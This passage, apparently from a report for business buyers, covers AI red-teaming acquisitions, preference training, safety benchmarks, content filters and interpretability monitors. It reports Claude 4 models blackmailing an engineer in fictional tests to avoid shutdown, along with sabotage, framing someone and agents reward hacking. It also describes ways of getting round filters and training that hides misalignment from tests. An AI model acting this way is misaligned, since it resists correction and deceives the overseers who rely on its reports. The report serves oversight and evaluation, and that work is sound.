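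Other security companies made similar purchases. *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, by Forrester, a research firm that advises technology buyers, lists eight in 18 months, including Check Point's purchase of Lakera for about $300 million and F5's purchase of CalypsoAI for $180 million. The prices, some of them estimates, total roughly $2.5 billion. Forrester says the acquiring companies wanted skilled staff and early customers, and above all did not want to be the only large vendor with nothing to say about AI security.

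The later buyers are more varied:

- Red Hat, which sells open-source software to companies, announced its purchase of the testing firm Chatterbox Labs in December 2025.
- OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo in March 2026, on terms it did not disclose, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). A notice from Promptfoo dated March 16 says that it has joined OpenAI.
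- Anaconda bought Enkrypt AI in August, as SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026) reports.
- Beacon, a holding company that owns 45 software businesses, bought Haize Labs in September, according to Dina (2026), in *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’*.
- The security company CrowdStrike announced deals in November for Dreadnode and for Fiddler, one of the explanation vendors in the FinRegLab lending study. Otto cites reported prices of $95 million and $400 million. Neither deal had closed when CrowdStrike announced them.

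Some vendors have stayed separate. HiddenLayer, for example, raised $100 million from investors in September (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*).

The purchases benefit customers. Forrester expects AI testing to be built into security products that companies already use, so they won't have to assemble it from separate tools. A bank that would never have hired a red-teaming start-up may turn on the feature in software it already pays for.

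### When a safety question becomes a security question

Red Hat describes Chatterbox Labs as a pioneer in "AI safety" and says that buying it adds "security for AI" to Red Hat's products. Safety and security overlap, but security work usually starts with an attacker, and AI can do harm without one. For example, a borrower might ask a bank's chatbot whether one missed payment matters, and the chatbot might wrongly say no. The chatbot could get a perfect score on a suite of attacks and still give this answer, which could hurt the borrower's credit record.

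Companies have good reasons to involve their security departments anyway, since these usually have budgets and established ways to rank faults, assign repairs and check them afterwards. Majumdar and colleagues want AI testers to learn from that experience. Feffer and colleagues thought researchers paid too little attention to failures that everyone agrees are unacceptable, and several of these, such as leaks of private data, are standard security problems. A bank, for example, needs to protect its chatbot from attackers as well as make sure it gives accurate advice about missed payments.

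CrowdStrike says it is moving from security towards safety. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, described safety as "letting AI run at full speed" inside a business with a human in control. The company's plans go beyond stopping attackers, because Fiddler's software also checks for invented answers and drift in agents' behaviour. But Kurtz's definition is about what customers can do with their agents, and leaves out the people those agents might mislead.

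Kurtz also introduced a "kill switch" that lets people stop any agent from outside the model. If it works, it provides part of the oversight capacity, but someone still has to notice the fault. Kurtz argues that companies will run more agents once they are sure they can stop them, which would also give each supervisor more agents to watch.

### When a model developer owns the tester

Ahmad and colleagues list independence among the benefits of outside red teaming, because it reduces real or apparent conflicts of interest. OpenAI bought Promptfoo, whose tool many companies had used to test models from OpenAI and its competitors. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, say in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers have used the tool, including teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500.

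In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it was buying Promptfoo because companies that let AI agents do real work need to test them systematically, find risks before launch and keep records for compliance. OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo's tests into Frontier, its platform for creating and running agents, and promised to keep developing the open-source version. Webster and D'Angelo added that Promptfoo would continue to support other companies' models.

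So far the open-source commitment has held. In November 2026, Agent Security Index found that the code still had a licence that lets anyone use and modify it, and that the latest release was from October 25. OpenAI has begun to wind down its own testing product, Evals, and now sends those customers to Promptfoo.

The purchase could also make testing more effective. A bank that finds a fault in a model can report it but usually can't retrain the model, whereas testers inside OpenAI can work with the people who build the models. Webster and D'Angelo mention access to research on the models as a reason for joining.

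The conflict of interest matters most when a developer uses Promptfoo to choose between an OpenAI model and a rival's. OpenAI could influence the choice without falsifying anything. Its staff could spend more time on tests that competitors fail, or take longer to add one that exposes a weakness in their own model. Open code gives some protection, since outsiders can inspect the tests and continue from a copy if they lose confidence in OpenAI. But they are less likely to notice that a test is missing. The promise also doesn't cover the testing built into Frontier, where OpenAI may supply the model, the platform and the test.

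New York City would not accept this arrangement for a required bias audit, because an auditor there can't work for the company that made the tool. Promptfoo is a developer's tool and isn't presented as an independent auditor. A customer should therefore be wary if a supplier cites its Promptfoo results as outside assurance about an OpenAI model.

Other owners have their own interests. Nvidia, Microsoft and Tencent publish three of the other leading free tools, and all three companies develop AI models. Security companies often sell filters alongside their tests, so they profit from finding faults that a filter can block. Haize Labs used to red team for leading AI laboratories, but its team will now work on AI for Beacon's own businesses, so those laboratories may have lost an outside tester.

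A company can reduce its dependence on any one tool's owner by running a second tool. One option is Inspect, a free tool from the British government's AI Security Institute, which doesn't sell models or filters. If the two tools give different results for an agent, someone at the company has to read the conversations and decide which to believe.

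## Preference training, content filters and safety benchmarks in company use

If red-teaming software shows a bank that its chatbot gives bad answers, the bank can retrain the model, filter what goes in and out, or switch to a model with better safety scores. Each remedy comes with a metric that can improve even if the chatbot still gives bad answers.

### How preference training works

A newly built language model has only learned to continue text. If someone types a question about a bank charge, it might continue with three more questions, because web pages often contain lists of them. Developers therefore train it on examples of good answers, and then usually on comparisons between answers:

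1. The model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A person chooses the better one.
3. The developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these choices.
4. The developer adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher with the reward model, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the developer fits the scores to people's choices with this formula:

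P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The predicted chance is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A is one point ahead, and 88% if A is two points ahead. The last step includes a penalty because the reward model only approximates people's judgement. Without the penalty, the first model can drift towards strange answers that score well but nobody would choose. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other.

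Constitutional training replaces many human judgements with written principles. In the version Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises it against one of the principles and rewrites it, and the developer trains on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices replace a person's.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method at Anthropic that works from one section of the company's constitution at a time. Claude invents a user with a difficult ethical problem, drafts the user's request and improves it. It then answers the request and rewrites the answer to fit the section more closely. Most of the improvement came from that final rewrite. Models trained on the rewritten answers misbehaved in about 1% of test cases, compared with 19% when the researchers left the rewrite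 out.

All of this depends on a judge who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Suppose someone who hasn't read a 90-page contract compares two summaries of it. They will probably choose the clearer one, even if it leaves out a penalty clause, and training on such choices will then encourage clear summaries that leave out clauses. *Scalable oversight* is the search for reliable ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't fully judge.

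An AI judge is cheaper than a person but can miss the same things as the model it is judging. Kutasov and colleagues used one of Anthropic's preference-scoring models to choose training examples for the ethical tests, and it did worse than a simple check for proper behaviour. They think the scoring model, like Claude at the time, was poor at recognising good behaviour in those situations.

### What companies use preference training for

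Companies that fine-tune a supplier's model add their own pairs of better and worse answers to the preference training the supplier has already done. When OpenAI added preference training to its fine-tuning service in December 2024, it recommended the method for subjective tasks in which tone, style and creativity matter. A customer-service manager can easily tell which of two replies sounds friendlier, so the company doesn't face the hard problem of judging work that people don't understand.

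This is a sensible use of the method, but calling the result "aligned" can mislead, because a model that reliably sounds like the bank may still give customers wrong information about missed payments. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) report a complaint that alignment has in practice become "business alignment", meaning the satisfaction of preferences about tasks such as summarising, copy editing and completing code. They distrust such arguments when no data supports them, but their own measurements, described below, give this complaint some support.

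A customer also can't tell from its training pairs alone what a model will learn from them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, then gave them the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents discussed. A bank that reuses its old training pairs on a new supplier's model should therefore test the result from the beginning.

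Developers with access to the whole training process can trace some unwanted behaviour to its source. Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models' training data and code, reported in September 2026 that the start-up Goodfire had traced such behaviour to individual examples in Ai2's preference training. Goodfire also tested targeted fixes that kept the model's broader improvements. A customer of a closed model could examine its own preference pairs in this way, but not the supplier's.

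### Training a model to pass the test

Kutasov and colleagues' experiments suggest that a company would learn less than it might think from retesting a chatbot after training it to fix the failures those tests found. Suppose a bank's red team finds 20 conversations in which the chatbot gives dangerous advice. The obvious response is to write 20 good answers, add some variations and fine-tune the model on them. The chatbot will then probably pass when the bank runs the tests again.

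The researchers were trying to correct a fault in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's safety training at the time consisted mostly of ordinary chat, while the tests gave the model tools and let it act by itself. The researchers concluded that this difference between training and testing was largely responsible. Many companies are now making the same move from chatbots to agents.

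The researchers retrained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, which involved blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Amount | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and fuller ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
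| More of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last two rows show equally good test results. But the researchers also ran a broader automated audit covering many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misalignment in the audit, while the model trained on giving advice did better. Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like dilemmas risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

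Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it released, on dilemmas similar to those in a blackmail test. The model almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on those dilemmas. Customers would have had trouble discovering this from the blackmail score.

Kutasov and colleagues think training on test-like cases makes sense for a narrow fault, such as a weakness to one particular trick for getting round a model's rules. If a chatbot gives the wrong opening hours, the bank can train it to give the right ones. The method is worse for a fault that is probably a symptom of something wider. In either case, the bank can withhold some tests from the people who do the retraining and use those tests to judge the result.

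The better methods also have limits. Documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut one model's blackmail rate from 65%, but only to 19%. The experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and the researchers can't rule out harmful behaviour that their audits don't cover. Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

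### What a safety benchmark measures

A company can buy a model that scores higher on a safety benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, instead of retraining a model. Ren and colleagues asked whether these scores measure safety or just general capability. If the scores rise whenever a developer builds a bigger model, the developer can advertise gains in capability as progress in safety.

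They began with 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the results of each benchmark on a common scale, with an average of zero and the same spread. A statistical method called principal component analysis then found the weights w that made the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is a model's rescaled result on the first benchmark, z₂ its rescaled result on the second, and so on. This single score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others.

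Next, the researchers ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. It is 100% if the rankings are identical, about zero if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer result.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
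| QuALITY | The model understands long texts (used in oversight research) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people are likely to prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | It resists tricks that people have written to get round its rules | −31.4% |
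| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge that could help to make biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The first four safety benchmarks in the table therefore look much like more capability tests. TruthfulQA scores had an 83.1% correlation with computing, so a developer could improve its score by spending more on computing. The negative figures mean that more capable models tended to do worse. Ren and colleagues estimate that around half of the safety benchmarks are closely correlated with capability, and add that a low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good.

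The result for MT-Bench, a standard test of how well a model satisfies human preferences, bears most directly on business fine-tuning. MT-Bench ranked models in nearly the same order as tests of mathematics and general knowledge did. A supplier that cites such a score as evidence of alignment is therefore mostly telling customers that its model is capable.

Even the formula for a score can mix safety with capability. A model is *calibrated* if it is right 90% of the time when it claims to be 90% sure. Suppose one model always claims 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, while another always claims 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly honest about their uncertainty. But the Brier score, a common measure in which lower is better, adds calibration error to a second term:

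confidence error² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

This simplified version, for a model that always claims the same confidence, gives 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second. The whole difference comes from accuracy. In Ren and colleagues' tests of chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

As with fairness toolkits, warnings from a benchmark's creators don't reliably prevent misuse. BBQ, a test of social bias, has two parts. In one, the question doesn't contain enough information to answer, so a model that picks somebody may be relying on a stereotype. In the other, the text contains the answer, and BBQ's creators included this part as an ordinary comprehension test for comparison. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind still reported the comprehension part as a safety measure. They found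 that scores on this part had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

A property can improve with capability and still matter for safety. If a more capable chatbot gives fewer wrong answers about medicines, fewer people will come to harm, whether the improvement came from a safety team or a larger model. Ren and colleagues accept that such properties can be desirable, but they argue that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that won't go away as models improve. They add that greater capability also brings new dangers, such as more knowledge about weapons.

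The reply works for researchers choosing what to study and for anyone checking a developer's claim to have made a special effort on safety, but it doesn't give the hospital a reason to ignore a truthfulness score. The hospital should check what the benchmark's questions tested, whether or not it is labeled a safety benchmark, because a model that avoids popular myths about history may still get a dose wrong.

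The correlations may also be less useful for comparing the models that companies buy today. The 26 models dated from 2024 or earlier and ranged from very small to some of the largest open models of the time. When models differ that much, capability can easily account for most of their ranking. Two leading models that a company is choosing between in 2026 are similar in ability, so a gap in their safety scores could reflect a real difference in training. The researchers expected the correlations to change and recommended rechecking them as training methods develop.

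### Why a filter's detection rate says little

A *content filter* is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that scores each request or answer and blocks those above a threshold. It does not change the main model. Companies use filters to enforce commercial rules as well as to prevent harm. Amazon's Guardrails product, for example, lets a customer block competitors' names as well as hate speech. Readers therefore can't tell from a report of 500 blocked messages how many were harmful.

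Vendors like to quote the share of harmful requests that a filter catches. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful, and that a filter catches 95% of the harmful ones but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 requests, it would do this:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Let through | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |

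Fewer than 9% of the flagged requests are harmful. If the filter blocks everything it flags, 999 customers with ordinary questions get no answer. An employee who spends two minutes on each flagged request needs about 36 hours to review them all, and after a day of false alarms may well start approving requests without reading them.

In a test where half of the requests were harmful, the same filter would flag 47,500 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones, so 99% of its flags would be right. A buyer therefore needs the false-alarm rate and an estimate of how common harmful requests are among its own customers, and it cannot work out either from the detection rate.

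A second, slower check can reduce the number of flagged requests the employee has to review. If it confirms 95% of the harmful requests that reach it and clears 90% of the harmless ones, about 190 flagged requests remain, and 90 of them are harmful. This cuts the employee's work by more than four-fifths, but ten harmful requests now get through instead of five.

The false-alarm rate can vary widely between filters. In 2025 Palo Alto Networks, which sells competing products, compared the built-in filters of three large AI platforms without naming them. Two of the filters blocked about nine in ten attempts to get round a model's rules, but one of them wrongly blocked fewer than 1% of harmless requests and the other about 13%. With the 99,900 harmless requests in the example, the first would raise fewer than 1,000 false alarms and the second about 13,000.

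A detection rate is also weak evidence of how well a filter works against people trying to avoid detection. In another 2025 study, researchers at Lancaster University and the testing company Mindgard tried to get past six filters, including products from Microsoft and Meta. Some of their methods disguised the text with unusual characters that a language model can still read, and in some cases the disguised requests got through every time. Mindgard also benefits from showing that filters fail, but a buyer can easily check such a result.

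Even without a clever disguise, an attacker can keep rewording a request. If a filter catches 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 wordings has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since a filter that catches one wording may catch similar ones. A company can also suspend an account after several blocked requests, which may help more than a slightly better filter.

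Filters are still worth having because they can stop a careless user or an unsophisticated attacker immediately, and a company can change one in an afternoon without retraining its model. Filters are much worse at catching wrong answers to innocent questions, such as the one about a missed payment, because nothing in the text looks harmful.

### Monitors that look inside the model

A filter that only checks text can also miss an agent that hides what it is doing. *Interpretability* research studies a model's *activations*, the numbers it calculates internally while producing an answer, whereas SHAP and LIME explain a model from its inputs and outputs.

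For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to explain neural networks completely. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that developers monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, which is becoming less informative. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing down its reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, turning from what *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) calls "ambitious reverse-engineering" to practical problems.

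One of the newer tools translates activations into ordinary sentences. Anthropic trains one copy of Claude to describe an activation in words, and a second copy to reconstruct the original numbers from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the words must have carried much of the information. This check is indirect because nobody knows what an activation really means, so researchers can't mark the description right or wrong. The tool helped researchers find the training data that caused an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to sometimes answer English questions in other languages.

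Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems based on such tools, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That is unusually direct for a company that builds and uses the product, and a buyer could reasonably hold an outside vendor's claims to the same standard.

Goodfire is the best-known company selling interpretability. In Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), its researchers describe a detector for *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to score well on a task without doing what its developers wanted. A coding agent might, for example, find the answer key instead of fixing the program. The researchers built the detector in a few steps:

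1. They collected activations from simple, artificial examples of code with and without cheating.
2. They averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other, which gave a direction in the model's internal space.
3. They looked at which passages of internet text matched this direction most strongly, and found passages about cheating and gaming a measure.
4. They built *probes*, small programs that detect the signal while the model works.

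The third step helps guard against finding a direction that responds only to some quirk of the artificial code. Such a direction would probably not have picked out a passage about computer makers designing machines to do well on speed tests. Goodfire reports that its probes catch cases that another AI model misses when it reads the agent's written reasoning, and that they generalise well beyond the examples used to build them. The probes also use little enough computation to run continuously, which is hard to do with a second large model.

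The company found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the combination of three open models and three benchmarks. Its description of reward hacking includes recognising a test and thinking about hidden checks, as well as copying a remembered solution. A programmer who wonders what the tests will cover isn't necessarily cheating, so these figures don't mean that agents sabotage half of their work.

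As with filters, a detector also looks better when the behaviour it is meant to detect is common. If most runs contain the behaviour, almost every alarm will be right, but a bank whose agents cheat in one run out of 1,000 could find that most alarms from the same probe are false. Goodfire has so far only shown that it can detect cheating. It suggests pausing suspicious runs and repairing the tasks that encourage cheating, and says it is still researching how much this would reduce the problem. Training a model to avoid setting off the probe might only teach it to hide the signal, much as training on the blackmail tests improved the blackmail score.

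Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. His main evidence comes from an old image-recognition model. One of its neurons responded to both cats and cars, which researchers had taken as a sign that networks combine unrelated ideas in a single neuron. Cammarata thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. He also reports that after ordinary improvements to the model's design, at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

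He calls the essay a working hypothesis, but other researchers have made stronger claims for and against it. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that one admirer called it the year's most important AI paper. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. A customer can buy a probe without settling this dispute, because a probe can detect cheating reliably even if the rest of the model isn't understood, though its success doesn't prove that anybody understands the model.

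OpenAI and Anthropic have both shown interest in the technology. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were investigating how the company's AI had caused security breaches. Anthropic already backs Goodfire. A purchase by OpenAI would raise the same conflict of interest as its purchase of Promptfoo.

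Most business customers can't use these monitors themselves because they reach a closed model over the internet and receive only its text, while a probe needs the model's activations. A bank that runs an open model on its own computers can install a probe, test it on planted faults and decide how to respond to its alerts. If it rents a closed model instead, it has to ask the supplier what the monitors detect, how often they are wrong, and whether the supplier will tell the bank about problems they detect.
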